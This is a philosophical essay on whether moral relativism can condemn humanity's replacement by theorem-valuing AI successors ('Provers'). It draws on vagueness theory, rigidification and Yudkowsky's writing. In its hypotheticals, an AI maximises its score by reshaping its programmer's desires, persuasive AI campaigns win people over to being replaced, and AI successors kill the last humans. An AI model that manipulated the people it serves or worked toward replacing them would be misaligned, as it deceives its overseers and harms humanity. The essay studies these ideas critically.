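Arbital gives reasons for counting only the extrapolated wishes of humans who are now alive, and not those of animals, the dead, or all intelligent beings in the universe. Animals' welfare may matter greatly, but that does not mean their extrapolated wishes should help to run the world, since they might want to rule over other suffering animals. If humans ought to include others, they would decide to do so after reflection, whereas including them at the start could make a mistake permanent. Living humans are also the ones who can object if a project ignores them.

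The appeal to reflection assumes that human reflection is the right place to start. A Prover could just as reasonably say that Provers would include humans if humans deserved it. The appeal to people who can object is a better way to keep the peace than to find out what is bad, and it would also favour any Provers powerful enough to object.

A reader's comment on Arbital lists several other schemes. One could give equal weight to all living people, to everybody who has ever lived, or to every creature whose wishes a machine could extrapolate. One could also weight people by their present influence, or count the future generations who would have existed. Yudkowsky hopes that people who disagree will naturally settle on equal votes for the living, but the commenter doubts that any of these schemes is so natural that nobody could argue for another. Counting future generations makes a large difference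 to R because, in the basic case, they are the humans whom the replacement prevents, and many of them would presumably have wanted to live.

### A question about meaning or a moral choice?

The answer depends partly on how ordinary speakers use "bad." If they use it for whatever their culture's standard condemns, then their culture is the reference group for R, even if Ada would prefer another. Beebe's reading of the experiments with Sam and the Pentar supports this account of ordinary usage. Survey answers could in principle show whether speakers apply their culture's standard, their own, or no one's in particular.

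However, a theory of meaning does not settle what to do. Ada could accept that English speakers defer to their culture and still wonder whether she should let her culture decide about the Provers. If a majority came to favour building them, she could stop using the word "bad" in the standard way and keep resisting.

People who design a procedure also have to make a moral choice from the outset about whose values deserve a hearing. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," Yudkowsky writes. He defends it as fair because programmers are ordinary people who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He also worries that most people might turn out to be selfish. In 2004 he refused to guard against this by writing a bill of rights into the design, and relied instead on a person with an off switch. In the later account on Arbital, the people who contributed to the project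 get a yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the machine tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everybody else if they had the power.

In making such a judgment by her own standard, Ada would be arguing in a circle if she said that human survival is the right standard because humans hold it, and that humans are the right group to consult because consulting them is best for human survival. A Prover could argue for the standard of knowledge in the same way. Neither argument gives an outsider any reason to accept its standard.

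She can avoid that circle by not offering the choice as a proof. She has to judge by some standard, and she can check whether the one she has holds up when judged by itself. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. You can ask what you would mean by "wisdom" if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask the wiser person who results to improve the definition, because each step starts from a meaning you already have. Asking what you would mean by "flongy" if you were flongier doesn't tell you what the word means, because you have no meaning to start from.

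A standard can fail this check. Suppose most of the hundred people think a question as grave as human replacement requires unanimity. Under majority rule, they would then have to reject majority rule. But several standards may pass. Yudkowsky allows that different starting points could lead to different stable results, each best by its own criterion, and he would accept any that made a good place to live. Ada could not accept them so readily if one was a world of Provers.

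Smith contrasts caring about justice with loving a city. During the siege of Leningrad, its citizens fought for a city they loved because they had grown up there. They did not need to think that people in Berlin were mistaken to love Berlin. Smith thinks we cannot regard justice this way, because disapproving of people who do not care about it involves thinking that they have gone wrong. If Ada chooses the human standard only because she was born human, she can fight for humanity as the citizens fought for Leningrad, but by Smith's argument she is not entitled to disapprove of the Provers. Smith claims only that we think of morality as binding on every rational creature, and he allows that we may be wrong to think so. A relativist can agree that we think of it this way and call that a mistake. She would then have to explain what Ada's disapproval of the Provers amounts to, if it is more than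 dislike.

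## Who counts as "we" if humans change by degrees?

It is clear who holds a human standard only if it is clear who is human. In the running case this is clear, because engineers build the Provers from scratch. But Torres describes people who hope that posthumans will be transformed versions of themselves. If humans turned into Provers gradually, there might be no obvious point at which they stopped being "us".

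### A thousand small steps

Imagine a series of beings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Member 0 is an unaltered human like Ada. Up to member 300, gene therapy and implants improve people's bodies and memories. Between members 300 and 700, hardware gradually replaces brain cells, until a computer runs the whole mind. After that, successive edits remove feelings and friendships, and member 1,000 is a Prover.

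In a series of beings numbered from 0 to 1,000, values change at a steady rate. Each member divides its concern between human survival and proving theorems, and member k gives proving theorems a weight of k/1,000. Member 400, for example, gives it a weight of 0.4 and human survival a weight of 0.6. The weights of neighbours differ by only a thousandth, so they would agree about almost every choice, but members 0 and 1,000 have no value in common.

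Suppose Ada thinks R is true or false by "our" standard, and wants to know which members "our" includes. Member 0 is one of us. A change of one thousandth seems too small to matter, so if any member is one of us, the next one is too, and so the Prover is one of us. But if we start by assuming that the Prover is not one of us, we can argue in the same way that Ada is not either.

This is a version of the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for such an argument: the cases form a finite series along some relevant dimension, neighbouring cases differ only slightly, and the word applies to the first case but not to the last. Someone who counts a Prover as one of us would reject the third condition and so see no paradox.

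Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, uses similar series to ask whether a person survives. In his Physical Spectrum, an operation replaces some proportion of his cells, from none to all, with exact duplicates. In his Combined Spectrum, the new cells also make the resulting person less like him, and the person at the far end is a replica of Greta Garbo. The person who wakes up after no replacement is Parfit, and Garbo's replica clearly is not. If every case in between has a yes-or-no answer, then at some point a few extra cells make the difference between Parfit and someone else, which he finds hard to believe. An experiment could not locate that point in the Physical Spectrum, because everyone who woke up would be inclined to believe that he was Parfit. According to course notes from Pomona College, Parfit uses the Combined Spectrum to argue against Bernard Williams's claim that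 questions about personal identity must have determinate answers.

Parfit calls such questions "empty" because once we know how much of the body and mind continues, we know everything that happens and only have to choose a description. He likewise thinks that someone who knows what large numbers of people did and said has no further facts to learn about their nation.

The question "Is member 500 one of us?" looks empty in the same way, since we already know what member 500 is made of and what it values. Parfit can leave his question unanswered without missing any fact about what happens, but a relativist who makes "us" the reference group needs an answer before R can be true or false.

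### How the boundary affects R

Suppose everyone who understands the phrase "one of us" applies it to members up to 300 and not to members after 700, and its use doesn't settle the cases in between. The cutoff, meaning the last member who belongs, could then be anywhere from 300 to 700. Suppose also that the group's standard is the average of its members' standards. With a cutoff of c, the average weight on proof is c/2,000, which is between 0.15 and 0.35.

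The verdict on R depends on how much the replacement gains and loses. Suppose it adds 3 units of proof and removes 1 unit of human survival. If the mean weights are w on proof and 1 − w on survival, the replacement is bad when 3w < 1 − w, that is, when w < 0.25. In the variant, suppose the Provers kill the last humans early enough to double the loss. The replacement is then bad when 3w < 2(1 − w), that is, when w < 0.4.

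| Last member of the group | Mean weight on proof | R | "Replacement by killing is bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.15 | True | True |
| 499 | 0.2495 | True | True |
| 500 | 0.25 | False (the futures tie) | True |
| 700 | 0.35 | False | True |

R is true only for cutoffs below 500. The claim about killing is true for every cutoff in the range, so Ada can assert it without deciding who counts as "we".

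The example assumes that "humanity" in R refers only to unaltered humans, no matter who counts as "we". Without that assumption, R might fail for another reason. If every member of the series counted as human, humanity would have changed enormously without being replaced.

### Is R true, false or neither?

Supervaluationists think vagueness arises because speakers have never decided exactly where a word applies. They count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. R is therefore neither true nor false, while the claim about killing is true. "Either the replacement is bad or it is not" is also true, because it holds wherever we put the cutoff.

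By the same reasoning, it is true that some member is the last of us, but this isn't true of any particular member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* imagines a supervaluationist who makes a similar claim about childhood and then adds, unofficially, that of course there is no sharp threshold. Critics wonder whether the first claim was honest.

The range from 300 to 700 seems too exact, because "borderline" has borderline cases too, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. This has a limited effect on the example. R stays indeterminate as long as there are acceptable cutoffs on both sides of the point where the verdict changes. The claim about killing stays true unless a cutoff of 800 or more becomes acceptable, because at such a cutoff the mean weight on proof would be at least 0.4.

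Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On this view there is a last member of the group, and R is either true or false, but Ada cannot know which. Williamson thinks the boundary depends on how people are disposed to use the word, in a way too complex for anyone to work out. He also argues that knowledge needs a margin for error. Ada can know that member 400 is one of us only if member 401 is too, because otherwise she would be right only by luck.

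In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty explains why this is hard to accept in moral cases. He imagines a zygote that develops in an incubator until it is a child. At first, we may destroy it to save a cat, and later we may not. If there is a sharp boundary, a microscopic amount of growth turns a permissible killing into an impermissible one, and we might then doubt that permissibility is as important as we thought. Similarly, if the cutoff is 499, adding one more member turns R from true to false.

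The objection has less force against R than against a rule about killing. By the group's standard, the replacement is worse by 1 − 4w units, which is 0.4 units when the cutoff is 300 and 0.002 units when it is 499. The loss shrinks gradually before the word "bad" suddenly stops applying, so someone who cares about how bad the replacement is can treat the exact boundary as unimportant.

Two of Dougherty's other challenges are more serious for R. Some philosophers argue that moral facts must be knowable to guide action, and the epistemicist's boundary is unknowable. The other challenge, which Dougherty takes from Miriam Schoenfield, also applies to supervaluationists. Suppose a linguistic anthropologist discovers that English speakers stop saying "one of us" at member 450. R is then true, but Ada would hardly think that a fact about usage had settled whether to resist the Provers. She already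 allows the group's values to matter, but this discovery is about the group's vocabulary. In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022), Hawthorne argues that various recent objections to epistemicism about morality fail.

Degree theorists hold that sentences can be partly true. Suppose "member k is one of us" is fully true up to member 300, and its degree of truth then falls by 1/400 with each member, reaching zero at member 700. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "If member 400 is one of us, so is member 401" is 0.9975 true. The argument that leads from Ada to the Prover feels convincing because each step is almost fully true, but the small errors in 400 of those steps add up to make the conclusion completely false.

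Partial membership can lead to a verdict on R in more than one way. We could say that R is true to the degree given by the share of acceptable cutoffs that make it true, which is 200 out of 401, or about half. Or we could count each partial member's view in proportion to their degree of membership. The mean weight on proof is then about 0.26, so R is simply false. If membership ended at member 600 instead of 700, the mean would be about 0.23 and R would be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that degree theorists need some justification for the particular numbers they assign, and here the verdict depends on those numbers.

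Many degree theorists also calculate how true a compound sentence is from how true its parts are. On their rules, if "The replacement is bad" is half true, so is its denial, and so is the contradiction "The replacement is bad and it is not bad". Dorothy Edgington's degree theory avoids this result by keeping classical logic.

Ada also has to decide whether to keep asserting R if she learns that it is a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor who calls Martha a woman and then learns that she is younger than she looks and a borderline case of "woman". It says he should retreat to saying that she might be one. On this view, Ada should stop asserting R and her neighbour should stop denying it. But Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro think that competent speakers may classify a borderline case either way without being at fault. If they are right, Ada can count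 member 450 as the last of us and go on asserting R, but she must allow her neighbour to choose member 550 and deny R.

### If the boundary moves with the speaker

Contextualists think that the boundaries of a vague word shift with the context of use. They compare such a boundary to the horizon, which a traveller never reaches because it moves as she does. The comparison fits "we" especially well because "we" is an indexical. It also suits a series in which each member feels safely human.

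Suppose each speaker counts as "us" everyone within 250 steps. Ada's group runs from member 0 to member 250 and has a mean weight on proof of 0.125, so R is true when she says it. Member 600's group runs from 350 to 850 and has a mean of 0.6, so R is false when member 600 says it. R is true for speakers from 0 to 249 and false for the rest. So in this example, a group that moves with the speaker gives the same verdicts as individual relativism, where each speaker's own weights set the standard.

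It also makes disagreement harder to explain. Members 249 and 250 have almost identical values, and their groups overlap almost completely, yet under speaker relativism the first can truly assert R and the second can truly deny it. The problem of lost disagreement seemed tolerable between Ada and a Prover, but now it arises between two members this similar.

Delia Graff Fara argues that the boundaries of vague words depend on what matters to the speaker at the time. Ada might count member 600 as one of us if she were recruiting allies against the Provers, but not if she were deciding who should inherit her house. R could then change from true to false because her purpose changed, even though her values and the facts stayed the same.

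Moving the boundary does not remove the paradox either, because one speaker can make the whole argument without moving it. Jason Stanley pointed out that words like "too" hold fixed the reference of an indexical such as "us". Ada can say, "If member 1 is one of us, then member 2 is too, and if member 2 is, then member 3 is", and so on, and "us" must mean the same throughout. Diana Raffman replies that vague words are not indexicals. In "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", the standard for "big" changes halfway through. Her reply may work for "big", but it helps little with "us", which is an indexical.

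Raffman now holds that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even within a single context, and that any choice among them is arbitrary. On this view, Ada could stop at member 400 or member 600 without making a mistake. R would be true relative to the first way of applying "us" and false relative to the second, which adds another relativity to the one moral relativists already accept.

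### Who belongs and what they value

The examples so far assume that each member's values are exact and that only membership is vague. If the values are vague instead, a sharp boundary does not guarantee a definite verdict on R. Suppose the group ends at member 400 by definition. Its members enjoy proving theorems, but nothing in their behaviour settles whether they value the theorems or the enjoyment. On one reading, their weights on proof are the ones given above, with a mean of 0.2, and R is true. On another, each weight is 0.1 higher, so the mean is 0.3 and R is false.

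The two kinds of vagueness can also combine. With cutoffs from 300 to 700 and weights that may be 0.1 higher, the mean could be as high as 0.45. The claim about killing was true for every cutoff, but with the higher weights it is false whenever the cutoff is 600 or more.

We can learn more about what a group values by questioning its members more closely or giving them choices between theorems and enjoyment, though some vagueness might remain. But if we already know everything about member 500, further study won't show whether it belongs to the group. An individualist such as Dreier avoids the question of membership, but still has to say what an uncertain speaker values.

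### Descent, values, recognition and culture

If no existing fact settles who belongs to "we", relativists need a criterion for membership, and designers of AI would need one too. A forum post, *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, considers giving every "person" a "vote" on the right ethical system and immediately raises the question of how to define a person.

Mary Anne Warren's work on abortion suggests that "we" could mean either humans or persons. As McBrayer explains, she distinguished being human, a biological matter, from being a person, a moral concept that defines the moral community. Having 46 chromosomes of the right type is enough to make something human, but she thought the set of humans and the set of persons might differ. An upload, for example, has no chromosomes but could still be a person.

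Neither biology nor the concept of a person gives a relativist an easy boundary. Biology doesn't provide a sharp line because living cells disappear gradually in the series. If "person" is a moral concept, we need a moral standard to apply it, so we cannot use it to find out whose moral standard counts.

The table applies some other criteria to the series, assuming that beings recognize one another as "us" when they are within 250 steps.

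| Who belongs | Members | Mean weight on proof | R | "Replacement by killing is bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with some living brain tissue | 0 to 699 | 0.35 | False | True |
| Anyone descended from unaltered humans, and those humans | 0 to 1,000 | 0.5 | False | False |
| Anyone who gives proof a weight below 0.4 | 0 to 399 | 0.20 | True | True |
| Anyone who gives proof a weight below 0.6 | 0 to 599 | 0.30 | False | True |
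| Anyone who shares mutual recognition with Ada | 0 to 250 | 0.125 | True | True |

Defining "we" by descent gives a definite answer, but it puts the Provers in the group that judges them. In Hanson's broad sense of "descendant", the group would also include AI systems that engineers had built from scratch. The table shows that if the group includes every member of the series, it no longer condemns even the killing.

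A test of shared values excludes the Provers from "we", and it could admit an AI that cared about human survival. But whoever sets the threshold for passing also determines the verdict, as the two rows for weights on proof show. The test might also exclude some humans. If Faggella values succession enough, he fails, and the group then condemns replacement partly because he has been excluded.

Mutual recognition fits Harman's idea of morality as an implicit agreement, but it doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Ada and member 250 recognize each other, as do members 250 and 500, but Ada and member 500 do not. There is therefore no group whose members all recognize one another and nobody else. If "we" means everyone connected to Ada by a chain of recognition, it includes the Provers again.

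An AI system trained on human culture could count as one of "us" even though it has no human ancestors in the ordinary sense. On Dogramaci's view, such a system might share our concept of badness. But a relativist is looking for a shared standard, and a system can learn what humans call bad without caring about it. The Provers, for example, might have learned every human moral word from our books and still cared only about theorems. Training on human culture is also a matter of degree, since later systems could learn mostly from texts that earlier systems had written.

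It is also not obvious how to combine the criteria. An upload might love human company, while a flesh-and-blood human might care only about theorems. Dougherty describes a similar puzzle about two balding men, one with 1,000 hairs spread over his head and the other with 1,500 hairs bunched above his ears. It seems vague which man is balder, and it may be just as vague whether the upload or the human is more one of us.

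A legislature could define "human" by law, for instance as anyone with at least half a living brain. Philosophers judge such stipulations by how simple and useful they are and how much ordinary usage they preserve. Member 500 of the series has had half its brain replaced by hardware, which is exactly where the verdict on R changes. Legislators who knew this could make the definition slightly stricter or looser to get the verdict they wanted, and a relativist who defers to the group could not object that they had drawn the boundary in the wrong place. The legislators could avoid the series by counting only people alive on a particular date, but they would have to justify the date.

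## Can we condemn a future whose people have come to approve of it?

Counting only people alive on a particular date would settle who belongs to the group, but people can change what they value. Suppose that in the decades before the replacement begins in 2100, the makers of the Provers use schools, films and persuasive AI to win people over. By 2100 nearly everyone welcomes being replaced, and the last humans die peacefully before 2300. If "bad" means whatever people disapprove of at the time, the campaign has made the replacement acceptable. Ada, speaking in 2026, wants to say that the replacement is still bad and that people have only stopped minding.

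The same problem arises for any theory that defines moral properties by people's reactions. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, calls it the problem of "depraved reactions". On one such theory, an act is wrong if the members of the agent's society, as they are at that time and in that possible world, would disapprove of it. If a mutation or a change in the atmosphere made people approve of torture for fun, the theory would permit it. Vallentyne finds this verdict on the act crazy, but he thinks the theory might still work for judging agents from their own perspective. Ada might similarly excuse the people of 2100 for acting on their values and still call what they bring about bad.

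### Fixing the world and fixing the time

A relativist can avoid the problem by rigidifying the standard, which means taking the standard people actually hold now and applying it to every other time and possible world. Philosophers use "actually" as an indexical that refers to the speaker's possible world, much as "here" refers to the speaker's place. If an outcome is bad when humans actually disapprove of it, then we judge outcomes in an imagined world by whether humans in the real world disapprove of them.

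That word alone does not help Ada, because a possible world is a complete history, so the actual world contains 2100 as well as 2026. If the campaign succeeds, the people who welcome their replacement in 2100 will be actual people who actually approve. To condemn a real future, Ada also has to specify the time, which she can do by adding "now".

The table compares two cases, assuming that people in the actual world disapprove of replacement in 2026. In the imaginary case, replacement begins in 2026 in a merely possible world where people already welcome it. In the real case, it begins in 2100 in the actual world, after the campaign.

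| What "bad" means when Ada says it in 2026 | Whose disapproval counts | Imaginary 2026 | Real 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people disapprove of | People alive when the replacement begins, in the world where it happens | Not bad | Not bad |
| What people actually disapprove of | People alive when the replacement begins, in the actual world | Bad | Not bad |
| What people now disapprove of | People alive in 2026, in the world where it happens | Not bad | Bad |
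| What people actually now disapprove of | People alive in 2026, in the actual world | Bad | Bad |

More generally, suppose someone in world a says R at time n, about a replacement that begins at time t in world w. Without either rigidifying word, R is true if and only if humans at t in w disapprove of the replacement. With both, R is true if and only if humans at n in a disapprove of it.

Dreier's speaker relativism already gives the results in the last row, because Ada's standard becomes part of her claim when she speaks. The extra words matter for theories that define value by what a group such as "we" or "humanity" favours, since a group's attitudes change over time. Assessor relativists can't add the words without giving up their theory. If the words fix the standard of 2026, the standard of the people of 2100 no longer affects whether R is true when they assess it. An assessor relativist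 can still say that R is true as Ada assesses it, but has to accept that it is false as the people of 2100 assess it.

### What remains relative

Vallentyne compares a rigidified moral word to "water". Suppose we define water as whatever has the chemical structure of the clear liquid that we drink and find in rivers here and now. We use this description to identify H2O, so a different liquid would not be water even if it filled the rivers of some other world and people there drank it. Similarly, we use the disapproval of people in 2026 to identify some feature of the outcomes they disapprove of. If that feature is cutting human history short, the replacement in 2100 has it whether or not anyone then disapproves.

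Vallentyne concludes that a rigidified theory is a form of objectivism, in which badness is the underlying feature and people's reactions only help us identify it. His argument assumes that people react to features of what they are judging, not at random. It also treats a long list of alternatives, such as "cuts human history short or causes pain", as a single feature, and treats two features as one if nothing could have either without the other. He accepts that we need finer distinctions to describe what people believe, which is where Dreier's theory ran into trouble.

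A relativist can accept that the feature is objective but say that the choice of feature is still relative to the speaker. The people of 2100 can rigidify too. If they follow the same rule as Ada, their word "bad" refers to whatever people disapprove of in 2100, and they speak truly when they deny R.

In the same 1989 paper, Lewis asked whether, on his definition, values merely happen to be what we are disposed to value or must be. He doubted that rigidifying removes the worry that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, and thought it mainly made the worry harder to express. Ada's situation shows why. Once "actually now" is part of the meaning of "bad", the sentence "If the campaign works, replacement will not be bad" is false. But she can still say that if the campaign works, people will use "bad" by the same rule as she does and will correctly refuse to apply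 it to their own replacement. Anyone troubled by the first sentence should be just as troubled by the second.

Lewis's definition offers some protection even without rigidifying. As Nolan explains, Lewis thought that valuing something means desiring to desire it, and that the ideal conditions for valuing it include imaginative acquaintance with it. The campaign might make people want to be replaced while wishing they didn't, or it might work only because they had never properly imagined a world of Provers. In either case, replacement would not be a value for them. But a campaign could also change what people would desire to desire even after properly imagining that world, and replacement would then be a value under Lewis's unrigidified definition.

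### The two calculators

Yudkowsky came to this problem through AI design. The philosopher Toby Ord had asked whether, on Yudkowsky's view, "I should do X" meant that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky answers that it does not, and explains why with the example of an AI that aims to do what its programmer wants.

The AI assigns 20 points to a world where the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X. It assigns 60 points to a world where the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. A world full of Y scores zero if the programmer still wants X. If X is scarce and Y is plentiful and stable, like iron atoms, the AI scores highest by making the programmer want iron and then supplying it. Yudkowsky thinks simple fixes will fail. A ban on modifying the programmer, for instance, would stop the AI from talking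 to them, because conversation changes people.

He argues that humans do not judge futures this way, because if we did, we would be glad to have someone make us want something easy to get. One reader objected that people who study ascetic philosophies seem to be trying to change their wants in this way. Another replied that ascetics change what they want as a means to an end, while their ultimate values stay the same.

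Yudkowsky then compares two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first is built to calculate 2 + 3, while the second is built to calculate what it will itself display. Only the first can get the answer wrong, because whatever the second displays is the correct answer to its question. Similarly, if the approval of people in 2100 is what makes their replacement acceptable, they cannot be wrong to approve of it.

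Yudkowsky thinks we are like the first. On his view, "right" names a fixed question that begins, "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and has around a thousand other parts. People can ask this question without being able to state it in full. The campaign would not change its answer, though it might make people stop asking it.

A later reader thought Yudkowsky had overlooked an easy fix. Designers could define human values by what happened before they switched the AI on, so that it would gain nothing by changing people's wishes afterwards. This fix applies rigidification to a machine's goal instead of to the meaning of a word. It would remove one motive for a campaign like the one before 2100, but it gives no reason to think that people had good values when the machine was switched on.

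### Dating the question

In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Ord asked where the fixed question comes from and whether it must be tied to a particular time. If someone's preferences change, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she wrong at one of those times? Ord also asked whether it matters if better information caused the change. He gave the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would value everyone's if she heard certain arguments, and asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's.

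Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to arguments that would change it. He thinks people ordinarily use "should" to mean what that starting point would lead to. On this view, Mary makes moral progress if she changes her values in a way her starting point allows for, but a hostile AI that reprograms her brain harms her, and something other than "should" then directs her actions.

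On this view, fixing a date does not freeze the opinions people held on that date. The campaign before 2100 could count as progress if it relied on facts and arguments, but not if it relied on conditioning. But the distinction is hard to draw. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that set out to persuade him, even if it told him only new facts. Yudkowsky agreed that he would not trust some AIs to tell him true facts, while he would trust others to give him drugs. He also accepted that people who heard the same arguments in a different order might end up with different values. He suggested considering all the possible routes and looking for agreement among the results.

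Ord raised a further problem, which is that people might approve of each change in their values but reject the overall result. At 30, Ada might approve of the values she will have at 50, and at 50 she might approve of those she will have at 70, even though at 30 she would reject them. Ord asked whether two good changes could make a bad one. Yudkowsky called such a sequence progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilization. But if that is progress, a fixed starting point does not rule out the Provers' values, since people might reach them through a series of changes that each seemed good at the time.

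Another commenter, Tom McCabe, imagined that the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" had reprogrammed everyone to like murder, victims included. He asked what an AI that serves human values should do:

- reprogram people to hate murder again;
- stop them from killing one another, although this would distress them;
- adopt their new values and create more people so that there could be more murders.

One reader answered that the AI would act on the morality it had before the change. McCabe replied that he had asked what it should do, not what it would do. Another reader wanted the AI to restore everyone's old values, and refused to take the moral arguments of "murder-lovers" seriously. McCabe warned that someone born in 1800 who travelled to our time might dismiss arguments against slavery in the same way. The reader accepted this as a general warning but would not apply it to murder.

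The two cases differ in how the change happens. McCabe's time traveller hears arguments and could assess them, whereas the people who like murder were given none. Someone who fixes a starting point, as Yudkowsky does, can therefore condemn the reprogramming and still tell the time traveller to listen. The makers of the Provers would have to show that their campaign was more like the arguments against slavery than like the reprogramming.

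### Is this relativism?

The commenters also disagreed about what to call Yudkowsky's theory. Allan Crossman thought it was close to moral relativism. On his reading, whether an action is good by a particular person's concerns is an objective matter, but nobody can show that one set of concerns is more correct than another except by using one of them. Roko agreed, and gave "moral anti-realism" as the more technical term. Another reader disagreed because Yudkowsky's theory lets us call a machine that maximizes paperclips an abomination. This reader thought a relativist would have to say that we cannot meaningfully morally judge something so alien.

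Relativism does not rule out condemning the Provers. Speaker relativists can condemn them by their own standard, and even Harman allows us to call the killing terrible. Crossman has the better argument if relativism is the view that no standard is absolutely correct. Yudkowsky could still deny that R is true only relative to a standard, because he thinks R answers a fixed question, just as "5" answers "What is 2 + 3?" The relativity lies in which question a creature asks. Vallentyne would stress the fixed answer and call the theory objectivist, while Crossman stresses that there is no neutral reason to prefer our question to a Prover's.

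### The slaveholder's fixed standard

A slaveholder in 1800 could also rigidify, saying that slavery is not wrong and fixing his standard as the one his society actually holds at that time. If his society approves of slavery, his claim is true and stays true after the abolitionists win. He might regard abolitionism much as Ada regards the campaign for the Provers. A Prover in 2300 could likewise fix the standard of knowledge and condemn any later Provers who came to value human life.

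A relativist can reply that rigidifying was meant to keep a claim stable, not to show that its standard is correct. Because rigidifying fixes her standard in 2026, Ada can also say that slavery was wrong in 1800 even if everybody in the slaveholder's society approved of it, which she could not say under an unrigidified theory. She does not have to adopt the slaveholder's use of "wrong" just because what he said with it was true.

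Moral learning is a harder problem. If the slaveholder uses "wrong" for whatever his society disapproves of in 1800, he can ask what it disapproves of, but he can't sensibly wonder whether its most basic attitudes are mistaken. Suppose he becomes an abolitionist in 1830 and fixes his standard again. His new opinion doesn't correct his old one, just as saying "Today is Tuesday" doesn't correct having said "Today is Monday" the day before. Similarly, Ada would know, without thinking about the Provers, that her society's basic attitudes in 2026 were right and that any later departure from them was wrong, though few people are that confident about the moral outlook of their own time.

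### Attitudes, idealized attitudes and procedures

The problem of moral learning is most serious if the relativist takes people's present attitudes, mistakes included, as the fixed standard. The relativist could instead use the attitudes people would have today if they knew the facts and reasoned well. Another option is to fix a procedure for changing attitudes, such as open discussion without drugs or deception, and accept whatever values result.

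A numerical example shows how these differ. Suppose, as in an earlier calculation, that people divide their concern between proving theorems and human survival, and that replacement is bad if they give theorem-proving a weight below 0.25. In 2026 they give it 0.10. With full information and good reasoning, they would give it 0.20. If they discussed the matter freely until 2100, drawing on experiences nobody had had in 2026, they would reach 0.30, but the campaign takes them to 0.60.

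According to the table, a change in people's values counts as an improvement under fixed attitudes if it brings those values closer to the fixed weight, and under a fixed procedure if it comes about in the right way.

| Change in the weight on proof | Present attitudes fixed at 0.10 | Idealized attitudes fixed at 0.20 | Procedure fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and arguments raise it from 0.10 to 0.20 | No | Yes | Yes |
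| A drug raises it from 0.10 to 0.20 | No | Yes | No |
| Free discussion raises it from 0.20 to 0.30 | No | No | Yes |
| The campaign raises it from 0.10 to 0.60 | No | No | No |

If we fix present attitudes, R is true and no change in people's basic values is ever an improvement. Fixing idealized attitudes also makes R true, but it allows people to be wrong about their own standard. The slaveholder in 1800 could then be mistaken if he approved of slavery only because of false beliefs about the people he enslaved. But if his approval did not depend on ignorance or poor reasoning, he would still approve after his attitudes were idealized.

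We could avoid this by requiring the idealized judges to be benevolent as well as informed, but the more requirements we add, the less people's attitudes explain what is right. Vallentyne points out that, without some limit on who the judges may be, we could define even squareness by the reactions of judges who detect it perfectly. Similarly, if we define ideal judges as people who always get moral questions right, their reactions can't explain what makes an answer right.

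Fixing a procedure leaves the most room for moral learning, since people can learn from experiences that nobody in 2026 could foresee. But it may not support Ada's verdict. In the example, free discussion raises the weight on proof above 0.25, so R is false. Under this procedure, the campaign is wrong because it manipulates people, but those people are right that the replacement is not bad.

People also have to choose the procedure for extrapolating their values. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky considers fundamentalists who insist that nothing should ever be allowed to change their values. He thinks people should always respond to factual arguments, but admits that this is a moral judgment. Extrapolated values can't define their own method of extrapolation either, because a program that tried to work them out by whatever method followed from them would either never finish or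 could produce any result. So everyone has to choose by the standard they already have, and the slaveholder might choose a procedure that gives enslaved people no say.

### Handing the decision to AIs that reflect

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values in response to moral argument. Societies throughout history have made terrible moral errors, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. We would not want the ancient Egyptians to have forced their values on every later society. If nobody locks in today's values, they will drift anyway, probably towards whichever ones spread most efficiently.

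Under the proposal, people would need strong evidence before the handoff that the AIs were not scheming. The AIs would also have to be good at philosophy, have proved themselves on less important decisions, and have stable preferences that changed only for good reasons.

Rigidifying fixes what a claim means without giving anyone control over the future, which is what the argument against lock-in is about. An Egyptian who called a future without temples bad, meaning bad by the standard of his own day, would not have forced anyone to build a temple. Ada can likewise judge the future by her 2026 standard and oppose any attempt to impose it on the people of 2100.

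Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if you know reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you have a reason to pursue it now, and compares this to a drink you would refuse if you knew it was poisoned. But learning about the poison helps you stay alive, which you already want. If reflection instead led Ada to stop caring about human survival, someone who judged the change by her present attitudes would count it as a loss, while someone who judged it by the procedure she followed could count it as progress, provided she had reflected in the right way.

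Much of the argument assumes that there may be objective moral facts for the AIs to discover. Relativists will be more interested in what the AIs should do if there are none. For that case, Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise among the theories that humans would accept after ideal reflection. If half of humans would want to maximize total welfare, for example, that theory would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament. The AIs would then follow an idealized human standard, and a change in the AIs' own values would not by itself be a reason to replace humanity.

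Another part of the proposal would let humans keep control of the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with most of the rest of the universe. Humanity could then survive, so Ada's standard of human survival would not by itself condemn the arrangement. But she would need some assurance that the AIs would keep to it after their values changed.

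## Does relativism require tolerance of successors' ends?

Ada can assert R and still wonder whether she may do anything about the replacement. Many people think a relativist may not, because she must admit that the Provers' standard is no less correct than her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* defines tolerance as a policy of not interfering with actions that rest on moral judgments we reject, when reasoning has not resolved or cannot resolve the disagreement. A tolerant Ada could still call the replacement bad, but she would not try to stop it.

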